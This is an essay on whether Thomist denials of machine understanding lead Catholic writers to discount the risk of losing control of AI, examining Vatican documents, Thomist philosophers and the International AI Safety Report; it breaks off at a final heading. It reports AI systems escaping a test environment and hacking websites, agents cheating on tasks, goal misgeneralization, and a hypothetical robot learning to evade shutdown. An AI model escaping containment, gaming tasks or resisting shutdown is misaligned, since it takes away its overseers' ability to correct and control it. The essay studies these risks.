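# Whether Thomist denials of AI understanding lead Catholic thinkers to discount the risk of losing control of AI

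## What Thomists deny about machines, and what losing control of AI means

Thomism is the school of philosophy and theology that follows Thomas Aquinas (1225–1274), a Dominican friar whose work the Catholic Church has long recommended for the education of its priests. Thomists hold that understanding is the act of an immaterial power, the intellect, and that a machine has no such power however well it performs. They also hold that wanting something, in the full sense, depends on understanding it, so a machine wants nothing either. Some Catholic writers who accept this view conclude that the only danger from artificial intelligence is that people will misuse it. Others who accept it still fear that AI systems could escape human control.

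They disagree about whether a machine that cannot understand or want anything can still escape the control of the people who run it. In July 2026 two OpenAI systems escaped the closed environment where the company was testing them, reached the open internet and broke into several websites, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to The News International's *UN experts say AI safety is ‘unravelling’* (2026). Two months later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, the computer scientist described AI agents that had escaped containment "to cheat on assigned tasks" and had done things that "would be crimes if committed by a human". A Thomist can accept that last phrase, because a crime needs a will and on the Thomist view the agents had none, but the break-ins still happened.

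### Intellect and will in Aquinas

Aquinas sets out his account of the mind in the first part of the *Summa Theologiae*, his survey of theology. His treatment of the intellect, which New Advent's *Question 79. The intellectual powers* reproduces in a 1920 English translation, depends on a difference between sensing and understanding. The eye sees a particular dog, with its colour and distance. The intellect grasps what a dog is, which applies to every dog and is what philosophers call a universal.

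Aquinas follows Aristotle in holding that the natures of the things we sense exist only in matter, and that we cannot understand them in that state. Something in the soul must therefore make them understandable, and Aquinas calls it the "active intellect". Plato needed no such power, because he thought natures existed apart from matter and a mind had only to encounter them. In a process called abstraction, the active intellect takes the images that the senses supply, leaves aside whatever ties them to one individual, and produces a universal. A receptive power, the "possible" or passive intellect, then takes in the universal. It starts out empty, "like a clean tablet on which nothing is written", a phrase Aquinas borrows from Aristotle. Aquinas thinks we know all this from experience, since we notice ourselves abstracting.

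He also claims that the receptive intellect "is not an act of a corporeal organ", and the argument about machines will rest on this claim. On this view, the brain does not understand in the way that the eye sees. Human understanding still needs the body, because the intellect has nothing to work on without sense images in good order.

Aquinas explains the will through his theory of appetite. In question 80 of *The Summa Theologica* (1947 edition), he writes that "some inclination follows every form", a form being whatever makes a thing the kind of thing it is. Fire knows nothing but tends upward by nature, a tendency Aquinas calls natural appetite. An animal can also desire what it perceives, which he calls sensitive appetite. A being with an intellect can desire what it understands to be good, and this intellectual appetite is the will. Even when the will seeks a single object, it seeks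 it under some general description, "because it is good". That is why people can hate every kind of thief, including thieves they will never meet, and can desire knowledge or virtue, which the senses cannot perceive.

In New Advent's *Question 82. The will*, Aquinas argues that everyone necessarily wants happiness, but that no particular good compels the will if a person could be happy without it. Reason can compare several goods, and the will can choose any of them. But whoever wills an end must also will the means it requires, as someone who wills to cross the sea must want a ship.

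Scholastic writers sum up the will's dependence on the intellect in the adage *nihil volitum nisi praecognitum*, nothing is willed unless it is first known. In question 82, Aquinas has an imagined objector use this idea to argue that the will cannot move the intellect. We will only what we understand, the objector reasons, so an act of will would need an earlier act of intellect, which would need an earlier act of will, and so on without end. Aquinas answers that the will can move the intellect, as when someone decides to learn an art. The regress stops at the intellect because "every movement of the will must be preceded by apprehension", but not every apprehension must be preceded by a movement of the will. Without an intellect, then, a will would have nothing to follow.

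### The argument that no machine has an intellect

Aquinas knew nothing of computers. Thomists who extend his account to them reason roughly as follows:

1. To understand something is to grasp a universal, for instance what a triangle is, and not merely to register this or that drawn triangle.
2. Whatever matter receives, it receives as something individual: this shape, in this place, at this time.
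3. So a power that grasps universals cannot be the power of a bodily organ or of any other material part.
4. Everything a computer does, its material parts do. Circuits pass from one physical state to another, and people give those states a meaning.
5. So nothing a computer does is an act of understanding, whatever the quality of its output.

The conclusion is about what kind of thing a machine is. A system that proves a hard theorem or passes a medical examination does not refute it, because the argument's last step allows for any level of performance. Thomists also deny that machines have sensation, because they hold that only living bodies can sense.

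The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, similarly concludes that AI has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think". Its reasons partly differ from the numbered argument, which is based on the computer being purely material. The note cites Aquinas on intellect and reason, but its discussion of AI's limits focuses on the machine's lack of a living body, a personal history and relationships with others.

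### Misuse, accident, loss of control, existential risk

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest thing to an agreed vocabulary for AI risk. More than 100 experts prepared it under Bengio's chairmanship, with advice from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It defines malicious use as using something, such as an AI system, to cause harm intentionally. This is misuse, as when a swindler generates fake voices or a would-be poisoner asks for laboratory instructions. Bengio and colleagues call it a malfunction when a system fails to operate as its developer or user intended, and their examples include legal briefs that cite non-existent precedents. In ordinary speech, the unintended harm that follows is an accident.

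Their scheme lists loss of control under malfunctions, but it involves much more than a fault. It means that "one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside of anyone's control" and that regaining control is either impossible or extremely costly. They define control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes halting it. A program that deletes a company's files has malfunctioned, perhaps disastrously, but if an engineer can simply switch it off, nobody has lost control of it in this sense.

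Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they can no longer exercise control. Their chapter deals with the active form. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both, and includes cases where people deliberately release highly autonomous systems. Misuse and loss of control can therefore overlap. For example, a person might instruct a system to evade all human oversight and then be unable to regain control of it.

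Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for active loss of control: a system must have the capabilities to undermine control, it must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity. The capabilities include "deception" and "situational awareness", but a note to the list defines each one by a system's observable outputs and their effects, and assumes nothing about consciousness or inner states. Deception, for example, is defined as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. These definitions remove most of the grounds a Thomist might have for objecting to the words. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) likewise uses "unintentional" loss of control to refer to what humans intend, not to any intention in the AI. The paper also allows that people could lose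 control of a system that is merely unpredictable and pursues no goal.

There is still disagreement about how strict the definition should be. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined the July break-ins for the UN. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), it counts as loss of control any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, even if control is not nearly impossible to regain. The July incident plausibly fits this definition, at least for a while, but not the stricter one, because people stopped it.

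The incident weakens an earlier reassurance. In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. By September the panel, which Bengio co-chairs, had found that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it were all present in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it declined to treat the uncertainty as a sign that these systems will stay controllable.

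Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some of the experts whom Bengio and colleagues survey think loss of control could lead to such an outcome, and others find this implausible. Loss of control and existential risk are separable ideas. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that humanity could lose control permanently and still survive, though it would no longer decide much. Conversely, a group that used AI to design a plague and then released it would threaten everyone's existence through misuse alone. A Catholic author can therefore take extinction very seriously and still attribute the whole danger to wicked users.

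### From "it has no intellect" to "the danger lies only in its users"

Written out in full, the inference that some Catholic writers draw, often in a single sentence, has five steps:

1. AI has no intellect.
2. So it has no will.
3. So it has no aims of its own.
4. So it cannot act against its users.
5. So the danger lies only in its users.

A critic who rejects Aquinas's theory of the intellect will object to the first step. Writers who accept that theory agree on the first two steps, since the second follows from what Aquinas means by "will", but they disagree about steps 3 to 5.

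Step 3 has respectable support in the Thomist tradition, and not only among Catholics. John J. Elmendorf, an Episcopal clergyman, based his manual *Elements of Moral Theology* (1892) on the *Summa Theologiae*. It teaches that when a thing's action is directed to an end it does not know, some outside cause must know that end, and that such things are moved by others rather than by themselves. *Antiqua et Nova* says much the same of AI systems, which "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them".

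Step 3 follows if "aims of its own" means desires for a good that the machine has understood, but not if it means any tendency that departs from what the user wants. A dog has no will in Aquinas's sense, yet it can still run away from its owner. Thomists also deny that machines have sensation, so fire is a better comparison. Fire perceives nothing, but in question 81, *Of The Power Of Sensuality*, Aquinas credits it with an inclination "to resist whatever destroys or hinders its action". A computer is an artefact and not a natural body, so whether it can have an inclination of that sort depends on his account of instruments and the agents who use them.

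Bengio and colleagues describe a modern example of the problem. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Nobody had given it the goal of reaching that spot, and we need not suppose that it wanted to be there. A defender of step 3 can reply that the tendency still came from the trainers, who gave the agent a direction without knowing which one. That seems right about the tendency's origin, but it does little to help someone who has to predict what the agent will do next.

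Step 4 is ambiguous in the same way. Acting against someone can mean opposing that person, which requires a will, or producing results the person doesn't want, which a faulty brake can do. The harder cases lie between the two, where a system works around obstacles, including people, as it searches for high-scoring actions, and the search may involve no understanding.

Step 5 would be doubtful even if step 4 were secure. Users who mean well still have accidents. In passive loss of control, people give their decisions away, so the machine need not act against anyone. One could defend the step by widening "users" to include designers, owners, regulators and everyone else whose choices shape a system. The claim would then be about responsibility and would probably be true, but it would leave open whether those people could stop the system once it was running. *Antiqua et Nova* holds that only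 human beings are moral agents, and also warns that their ability to maintain control over increasingly independent systems "may effectively diminish".

### How much authority a Church document has

Catholic documents on AI differ in authority. An encyclical is a letter in which the pope teaches in his own name, usually to the whole Church and often to everyone else too. It is part of his ordinary teaching, and Catholics owe it religious assent even where it defines no dogma. A note comes from one or more of the Vatican departments, called dicasteries, that assist the pope. If he expressly approves it, it shares in his ordinary teaching authority but ranks below an encyclical. *Antiqua et Nova* is an approved note issued jointly by the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education. The International Theological Commission is a group of theologians who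 advise the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith. Its studies can be influential, but they are not acts of the Church's teaching authority, even when the Vatican approves their publication. Authority also varies within a document, so a statement about human dignity binds a Catholic reader far more than a passing judgement about what machine learning will be able to do.

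## What Vatican documents from 2020 to 2026 say about losing control of AI

Popes and Vatican departments have denied for several years that machines think or understand, but they do not conclude that the user is the only danger, as they would if they followed the five steps above. Since the beginning of 2024 they have written several times about people losing control of AI systems or losing control through them, though they differ over what would be lost and how. They also give different reasons why a machine cannot understand, only some of which come from Aquinas. All of these texts predate the break-ins of July 2026.

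### The Rome Call and Pope Francis, 2020 to 2024

The earliest document, the *Rome Call for AI Ethics*, says little about whether AI understands or about the risk of losing control of it. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a body of scholars that studies bioethics for the pope, signed it on 28 February 2020 with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government. OpenAI published GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, three months later. The signatories committed to six principles (transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy) and singled out facial recognition as a technology that needed regulation.

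The Rome Call for AI Ethics (2020) quotes the Universal Declaration of Human Rights on human reason and conscience but does not discuss whether machines understand. It addresses control only indirectly, by requiring that people be able to explain what a system does, that someone be accountable for it, and that it work reliably. An engineer worried about losing control of AI would want the same things, but the principles assume that a system stays under its operators' control. The Call also carries little weight as Church teaching, since a papal academy drew it up for companies and governments to sign.

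Francis discussed the subject at length in his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024. He proposed speaking of "forms of intelligence" in the plural, to emphasize the "unbridgeable gap" between these systems and a human person. He called the systems "fragmentary" because they can only imitate or reproduce certain functions of human intelligence. That reason alone leaves open whether the gap would remain if a system reproduced nearly all the functions, but the word "unbridgeable" suggests that Francis did not expect any combination of them to amount to a person.

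Early in the message, Francis said that some of the options technical progress places in human hands could put human survival at risk. Later, in a passage on the refusal of limits, he warned that people who try to overcome every limit through technology risk losing control over themselves and falling into a "technological dictatorship". He attributed this loss to people's own wish for mastery, which he elsewhere called the technocratic paradigm, and did not describe machines escaping human control. Near the end, he asked states for a binding treaty on the development of AI as well as its use, which suggests he did not think bad users were the whole problem.

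In June 2024, Pope Francis came closer to the question of control when he spoke to the G7 leaders in southern Italy. He began by saying that AI is above all a tool, and that its benefits and harms depend on its use. But he called it a tool *sui generis*, of its own kind. A knife is under the control of the person who holds it, whereas AI can adapt by itself to the task it receives and, if designed to, can make choices independent of a person to reach the intended goal. In this account, people still supply the goal, but the AI may reach it by a route nobody chose, as the systems behind the July 2026 break-ins did.

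Francis said that the machine makes "a technical choice among several possibilities", whereas human beings "in their hearts are capable of deciding", and the Vatican later quoted these words in *Antiqua et Nova*. Aquinas, by contrast, assigned choice to the will and denied it even to animals, so a strict Thomist would say that a machine does not choose at all. Francis's looser vocabulary let him talk about machines selecting among options and insist that people keep control over the selection. He told the leaders that human dignity itself depends on that control.

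Francis also told them that generative AI develops no new concepts and only repeats what it finds in its data, in an appealing form. A Thomist would agree that it develops no new concepts. But Francis was describing how the software works, and later software could prove that description wrong, though it could not disprove the Thomist argument.

### What AI lacks, according to *Antiqua et Nova*

*Antiqua et Nova*, written by two dicasteries, begins by objecting that people speak of human and artificial "intelligence" as though the word meant the same in both cases. In AI research the word has a functional meaning. The document's example is the Turing test, which counts a machine as intelligent if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human being's. *Antiqua et Nova* argues that such a test covers only certain intellectual tasks and judges the responses "regardless of how those responses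 are generated". It says that in a human being, intelligence belongs to the whole person.

*Antiqua et Nova* then sets out the older tradition. It describes knowledge as having a "capacity for abstraction that grasps the nature and meaning of things", which sets human beings apart from animals. Paragraph 14 quotes Aquinas on two ways in which the same power works. As intellect it grasps a truth inwardly, and as reason it inquires step by step. The document adds that the intellect's capacity to go beyond the material world belongs to the soul. A Thomist could argue from these premises alone that no machine has an intellect.

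In paragraphs 30 to 35, on the limits of AI, the dicasteries leave most of this aside. They write that AI stays within a "logical-mathematical framework", while human intelligence grows through sensation, emotion, dealings with other people and the particular circumstances of each moment. A person can learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset. A Thomist would call AI's limits permanent, but the dicasteries' wording is inconsistent on this point. They speak of "inherent limitations" and say that no device working solely with data can measure up to such experiences, but they also compare human intelligence with "current AI systems" and say that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment".

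In paragraph 34, the dicasteries explain why the denial matters to them. If intelligence is a set of functions, people may come to be valued for the functions they can perform, which would harm those who cannot perform them, such as an unborn child, an unconscious person, or an old person who is suffering. The dicasteries' later statement that AI is "a tool, not a person" has a similar purpose. It comes in a discussion of human relationships, just before warnings that children may learn to treat teachers as dispensers of information. In these passages the dicasteries deny that machines think to protect people from being measured against them, and they do not offer the denial as a reason to think the machines are safe.

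### Control in paragraph 45, survival in paragraph 101

In paragraph 45 the dicasteries say that AI systems may follow "paths that humans cannot reconstruct", but ultimately pursue goals that people have assigned and are governed by processes that designers and programmers have established. But the dicasteries add that as models become more capable of learning independently, people may become less able to control them and to make sure they serve human purposes. They then ask how people can make sure that AI is "ordered for the good of people and not against them". AI researchers call this the alignment problem. "Ordered" is also a scholastic word for being directed to an end, whether or not the thing directed knows that end.

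The dicasteries therefore accept step 3 of the inference, that a machine has no aims of its own, without concluding, as in step 4, that it cannot act against its users. They do not explain how a system that pursues only assigned goals might work against people. The simplest explanation is that someone assigns it a goal that differs from what they need. The coin-collecting agent described earlier is a harder case for them, because "goals that humans have assigned" fits it only if "assigned" includes whatever a training process happens to produce.

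The dicasteries discuss human survival more than fifty paragraphs later, in a part of the note about war. After condemning weapons that strike without direct human intervention, they write in paragraph 101 that it is "a small step" from machines that kill autonomously with precision to machines capable of large-scale destruction. For this reason, they say, some AI researchers have spoken of an "existential risk" to entire regions or to humanity itself. They write that the danger "demands serious attention", connect it to a long-standing concern about technologies that make war uncontrollably destructive for civilians, and repeat the Second Vatican Council's call to evaluate war "with an entirely new attitude".

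Paragraph 101 presents existential risk as an extension of the danger from autonomous weapons, which is unusual. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and it did not mention autonomous weapons. The usual argument is that general-purpose systems could competently pursue the wrong goals, and such a system might do its damage through computer networks, laboratories or persuasion. A reader who knew the subject only from paragraph 101 could reasonably conclude that a ban on autonomous weapons would deal with most of the danger.

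In paragraph 102, the Vatican writes that "theoretical risks" deserve attention, but that "the more immediate and pressing concern" is that malicious individuals might misuse AI. The dicasteries reason that AI, like any tool, extends human power, and that its future capabilities are unpredictable, whereas past atrocities are a clear warning of what people do with power. This argument rests on timing and the historical record. The phrase "like any tool" reflects some of the Thomist philosophy, but the dicasteries do not argue in this paragraph that AI is harmless by itself because it lacks an intellect or a will. They also do not reach step 5 of the inference, since calling one concern more pressing does not rule out others.

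*Antiqua et Nova* ranks dangers in the same order when it discusses misinformation. It accepts in paragraph 86 that AI produces falsehoods nobody intended, with consequences that can be grave, but in paragraph 87 it calls deliberate manipulation "an even more troubling problem". Here, as in the earlier passage, it acknowledges unintended harm and then turns to deliberate wrongdoing, which moral theologians have more practice in judging.

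The dicasteries write that independent learning may weaken control (paragraph 45) and that machines might threaten human survival (paragraph 101), but they never consider whether weakened control could cause that threat. In a passage on idolatry, they also write that humanity is "increasingly ceding control" of the world's resources to machines, which is close to what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control. The three observations appear under separate headings, on human decision-making, war and the relationship with God.

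### The scientists' report of the same week

*Antiqua et Nova* appeared on 28 January 2025, a day before the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts prepared with Bengio as chair. The report sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which are effects on society as a whole, such as unemployment or dependence on a few companies.

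The dicasteries and the scientists both discuss the economy and work, the concentration of AI in a few corporations, privacy, and the energy and water that large models consume. Both also worry about deepfakes and the manipulation of public opinion. Under malicious use, however, the scientists examine cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, which a small group could use to do damage on a very large scale. The dicasteries' examples are mostly fake images, manipulation, surveillance and war, so their note is less specific than the scientists' report even about malicious use, the danger the dicasteries rank highest.

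The scientists listed loss of control under malfunctions, separately from weapons, as they did in their 2026 edition. They called the scenarios hypothetical and reported broad agreement that the systems of the time could not cause them. They found that experts disagreed about the next few years. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought it deserved attention because it would be so severe.

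In January 2025, the scientists and the dicasteries agreed on which dangers were immediate but differed on how to treat one that was not. The scientists described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may spend effort on a problem that never arrives, while those that wait for strong evidence may be unprepared if it does. The dicasteries based their warnings on history, and a danger without precedent cannot rank high by that method, however likely it is.

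The judgement about timing has also weakened, because by September 2026 the UN's scientific panel had found the main conditions for loss of control together in a real system. The order of priorities in paragraph 102 of *Antiqua et Nova* depends on an estimate of what AI could do in early 2025, so a Catholic can revise it without contradicting the document's doctrine.

### *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* and artificial general intelligence

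The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (March 2026) is mainly about transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome ageing, death and other human limits, and posthumanism, which denies that there is a distinct human form worth preserving. The commission approved the text unanimously, and Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, who heads the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, authorised its publication with Leo XIV's approval. *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* has less authority than *Antiqua et Nova* because it is a theologians' study, but it goes further on the control of AI.

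The International Theological Commission starts by disputing the idea that people need only separate good applications of technology from bad ones. That approach "seems to many" to be enough (paragraph 31), but it assumes technology is "nothing more than a tool in our hands", whereas the commission thinks a tool and its user shape each other. Once a country builds motorways and fast railways, people live further from their work and organise their families differently. The commission thinks the effect goes deeper with technologies that bear on what and how we think, and it calls digital technology "a real living environment". This counts against step 5 of the inference, since people who have changed in response to a technology are no longer judging it from outside.

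In paragraph 36, the commission writes that individuals cannot always control the algorithms of present-day AI, and that at times companies and states cannot either. It attributes this partly to secrecy, because no public authority has seen the algorithms of some systems. Secrecy limits public oversight, but a company may fully control a system that it hides from the state. The commission's next sentence, however, is about the system itself: "The development objectives are managed independently by the system." That is hard to reconcile with *Antiqua et Nova*, where AI pursues the goals people assign. The commission does not elaborate, so the sentence could mean that systems set their own ends, or only that they choose intermediate steps towards ends that people have set.

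In paragraph 38 the theologians discuss AGI, which they expect to replace "all computational and operational aspects of human intelligence". They say that where people have "consciously weakened or abandoned" some aspects of human intelligence, AGI could have profound consequences that "risk escaping human control". Their technical account is weak, because they think AGI will depend on very high computing speeds from future quantum processors, although the companies trying to build it train neural networks on conventional chips. Their statement about control does not depend on this detail.

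In paragraph 39, the International Theological Commission describes a "hyperconnected" world where economic, political and military events speed up until nobody can govern them. It reports a further hypothesis that people will then ask AI to manage the problems AI has created, until the process becomes irreversible. In this scenario, people give up some of their own abilities before any machine escapes their control. All of this is passive loss of control. The commission does not discuss the active form, which most worries the computer scientists. It is also wary of fatalism, and points out that some people present the process as destiny even though human beings would have started it.

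In paragraph 41, the theologians call AGI "still far off", but in the next sentence they leave open whether it is "a distant dream or an imminent innovation". They complain that the people racing towards it sometimes lack caution.

In these paragraphs, the International Theological Commission allows AI a "type of knowledge", though one "without a body, without limits, without ties, and without moral sense", and considers knowledge of this kind a threat to the true good of humanity. It does not say here that AI fails to understand. It treats what machines lack as a reason for alarm, rather than as a reason to conclude, as in the inference discussed earlier, that machines are no danger in themselves.

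### *Magnifica Humanitas*

*Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV's first encyclical, outranks every other text discussed here. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the condition of industrial workers, according to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The date fits his stated reason for choosing his papal name. The International Theological Commission quotes him as saying that the Church offers its social teaching in response to "another industrial revolution" and to new challenges for "human dignity, justice and labour". The encyclical has five chapters and 42,000 words, according to Villanova University's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical, “Magnifica Humanitas”* (2026).

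In paragraphs 97 to 99, Leo writes that AI is "cultivated" rather than "built", that its inner workings remain largely unknown, and that it does not understand what it produces. AI researchers often say, similarly, that modern systems are grown. Engineers choose a design, data and a way of scoring results, and a training process then adjusts billions of numbers until the scores improve. Nobody writes the rules that the finished system follows, and researchers have so far worked out only a small part of them.

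This differs from the Vatican's account sixteen months earlier, when the dicasteries described AI systems as governed by processes "established by their designers and programmers". Designers do establish the training process, but if AI is cultivated, they have much less control over the system that results. They can test it in the situations they think of, but they cannot tell from its workings what it will do in others.

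Leo discusses alignment in paragraph 107. The word commonly covers both whether a system will do what its makers intend and whether those intentions are good. A Catholic who locates all the danger in human beings could discuss only the makers' intentions, but loss of control concerns whether the system will do as they intend. Paragraphs 97 to 99 give reasons for concern about this whatever the makers' motives, because good intentions do not enable anyone to predict how an opaque system will behave.

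### How far the official denial is Thomist

In paragraph 99, Leo argues that AI lacks understanding because it has not had experience, relationships or a spiritual perspective. His reasons are close to those in *Antiqua et Nova* and differ from the argument that understanding is immaterial, so a material computer cannot have it. A Thomist might read "spiritual" as a reference to the immaterial soul, but experience and relationships belong to a different line of thought, which begins from the person living among others.

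The two lines of argument can seem to conflict. On the Thomist argument, a computer cannot understand because it is wholly material, but *Antiqua et Nova* counts the lack of a physical body among AI's deficiencies (paragraph 31). Aquinas believed that angels have no bodies, senses or childhood and yet understand far better than human beings do. He could not have accepted the lack of a body as a sufficient reason for denying that something understands.

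A Thomist can reconcile them by holding that humans and angels understand in different ways and that a machine can understand in neither. Humans abstract from what their senses give them, and a machine has no sensation. Angels need no senses because they are immaterial, but a machine is made of matter. On this reading, the official texts give the part of the argument about human understanding and omit the part about matter, perhaps for the sake of their audience. The dicasteries say that they want *Antiqua et Nova* to be accessible to readers outside the Church, and such readers will more easily accept that a chatbot has never been ill or in love than that the intellect has no bodily organ. Unfamiliarity with Aquinas is unlikely to explain the omission, at least in *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*, since the International Theological Commission lists among its drafters Simon Francis Gaine, a Dominican,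 and Reinhard Huetter, who have both written extensively on him.

A critic of paragraphs 97 to 99 may ask how Leo can know that these systems do not understand if nobody knows much about how they work. The answer depends on the reason for denying that they understand. A Thomist can reply that the argument from matter applies to any arrangement of circuits, so there is no need to inspect them. Leo's reason, that the systems have not lived a human life, answers the objection only in part. One can know this from outside, but one must still show that understanding requires such a life, which many philosophers of mind would dispute.

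The grounds also differ in how well they would hold up as robots improve. An engineer could give a robot cameras, sensitive hands and years of stored memories of the people it had worked with. Defenders of *Antiqua et Nova* would then have to explain why these did not amount to a body, a history and relationships. They might say that the robot was not alive and felt nothing, while Thomists could keep their argument as it is.

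## The view that AI is only an instrument and the danger is its misuse

The Vatican's documents stop short of treating the user as the only danger. Some Catholic writers go further and dismiss the fear that AI could escape control, while others with the same view of machines only think that human wrongdoing matters more. They use four arguments, which they often run together:

- A machine has no will, so it cannot rebel.
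- A mind truly superior to ours would see that exterminating humanity is evil.
- A machine without understanding will stay too incompetent to be dangerous, or is dangerous only because people trust it too far.
- Talk of machines that act for themselves lets the people who make and use them escape blame.

These arguments have different premises, and a reader can accept some of them without the rest.

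### Feser on real and simulated intelligence

The American philosopher Edward Feser, one of the best-known Thomists writing in English, defends the denial of AI understanding in detail. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) replies to four academics who argued in *Nature* that AI has already reached the human level. They informally defined general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Feser compares this to defining gold as a yellow metal. Pyrite also fits that definition, so nobody can use the definition to tell real gold from an imitation.

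Feser thinks intelligence consists in forming abstract concepts, joining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. In human beings, skill in mathematics or language follows from those powers, but something of a different nature could show the same skill, as heavy water is clear and liquid without being ordinary water. He is sure that computers are such a case because they respond to the physical properties of symbols and not to their meaning. The two match closely enough for the output to look like the work of someone who understands. He compares this to stage magic, in which magicians use ordinary means to produce the appearance of magic and get no nearer to real magic however much they improve their tricks. More data and better algorithms, Feser writes, likewise give only "a more convincing simulation".

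Feser's analogy between AI and conjuring sets no limit on what the simulation can do. One commenter on his essay asked whether there was any specific behaviour that computers would never produce because they lack intelligence. Another, defending Feser, replied that behaviour was irrelevant. A third pointed out that if computers independently developed technologies to wipe out humanity, the consequences would be massive whether or not the intelligence was real. The essay does not discuss an AI takeover, and its analogy gives no reason to rule one out, since a conjuror without magical powers can still steal from his audience.

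### Without a will, a machine cannot rebel

Gonçalo Costa, who teaches an online course in Thomist philosophy, makes this argument for a general audience in The Respectable Thomist's *Mind-like Machinery and Godlike Mind* (2026). He starts with the plot of *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, in which a machine becomes self-aware, calculates that humanity is a threat or a nuisance, and decides to destroy it. Costa asks why a machine should come to want anything merely because it is intelligent. He thinks the plot depends on voluntarism, the view that the will comes first and the intellect only works out how to get what the will has already chosen. In his account, screenwriters who hold this view without knowing it give the machine "interests" without explaining where they come from, then have it crush its rivals. For Aquinas, wanting follows understanding, so a machine that doesn't understand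 anything has no wants.

Michael Augros, a philosopher at Thomas Aquinas College in the United States, presented a stronger version in a ten-part series of online lectures. Real Physics' *Our Coming AI Dominion* (2026), a blog post that summarises them, says he distinguishes two kinds of activity. When one gear turns another, the action passes from one thing to the next. When an animal sees or a person understands, the activity stays within the one performing it, so only something that is a single whole, such as an organism, can perform it. A machine is a collection of parts that act on one another, and giving it a robot body only adds more parts. Augros concedes that machines may be able to do almost everything people do, and do it better, but he holds that they cannot originate goals, which people have to supply. The blogger adds that a machine will not avoid fire to preserve itself unless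 someone builds that drive into it, and concludes that "our AI overlords will be human".

If Aquinas is right about the intellect, no machine can hate, envy or resent anyone, however fast or complicated it becomes. This argument rules out the malicious machines of science fiction films. It also has an advantage over many other reassurances about AI, because it does not assume any limit on how capable machines can become.

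But people could still lose control of a machine whose goals all came from them. They would be safe only if they supplied the goals they meant to, and if the machine could always pursue those goals without getting round its operators. The agent that ignored the coin and went to its old location shows that people can supply a goal by accident. The blogger's remark about fire suggests how a machine might get round its operators. Suppose an engineer trains a robot to fetch boxes from burning buildings. A robot that burns delivers no box, so training will favour robots that avoid the flames, even if the engineer never thinks about self-preservation. Such a robot does not value its own existence, but in some circumstances training could also favour avoiding a person who is about to switch it off, since being switched off would also stop it from delivering the box.

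Some Thomists already grant machines goals of this limited kind. Pakaluk (2026), in *Contradictions in Natural and in Artificial Intelligence*, a talk to the Pontifical Academy of St Thomas Aquinas, denies that AI has any natural end or any orientation towards truth, but allows it "the operational goal of predicting the next token", a token being a small piece of text. Augros makes a similar allowance in *AI Has No Soul*, published in the National Catholic Register. He argues from the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its doctrine, that intellect and will belong to a spiritual soul, which God creates directly and no developer can make, but he writes that an imitation of a mind can still do real good or harm. He points out that a thermostat "decides" to turn on the heating without any awareness, and the room gets warm. A machine without awareness can likewise have a harmful effect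 that nobody wanted.

### A superior mind would know better

In his second argument, Costa supposes that he is wrong about machines and that one has a real intellect, greater than any human's. An intellect can know moral truths, and Costa thinks a healthy person can simply see that exterminating the human race is intrinsically evil. He argues that a greater intellect would see this more clearly and, because the will follows the intellect, would not exterminate us. Costa concludes that a real artificial intelligence is impossible and that, even if one existed, it would not exterminate us. He adds that saying otherwise would imply that Hitler reached rational conclusions from false premises.

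Costa is right to challenge the assumption that pure reason would recommend extermination. Anyone who believes in moral truths has grounds to doubt that a mind would stop recognizing them because it became more intelligent.

But even for the mind Costa imagines, his conclusion follows only if seeing the good clearly is enough to make a mind choose it. Costa makes an exception for human beings whose passions dominate them, but Aquinas taught that some angels also sinned, although their intellects far exceed ours and they have no bodily passions to mislead them. These angels wanted something good but refused to seek it in the order that God had set, and Christian tradition regards them as dangerous to humanity.

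The argument also doesn't show that existing systems are safe. It concerns a being that Costa himself calls a philosophical absurdity, because he thinks inert matter can never acquire an intellect. He says today's language models would be better named "Artificial Stupidity", and he contrasts the moral sight of a true intellect with "the sociopathic blindness of algorithmatized silicon". If he is right, existing machines lack the moral sight that was supposed to make a superior mind safe.

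His account of voluntarism also causes him difficulty. He objects that modern philosophers reduced the intellect to "a calculating engine" that finds the most efficient means to whatever the will has decreed. This describes a program that searches for ways to raise its score fairly well, even if, as a Thomist will say, it describes human beings badly. Computer scientists can worry about such programs without believing that real intellects work that way.

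### Too incompetent to be dangerous, or too readily trusted

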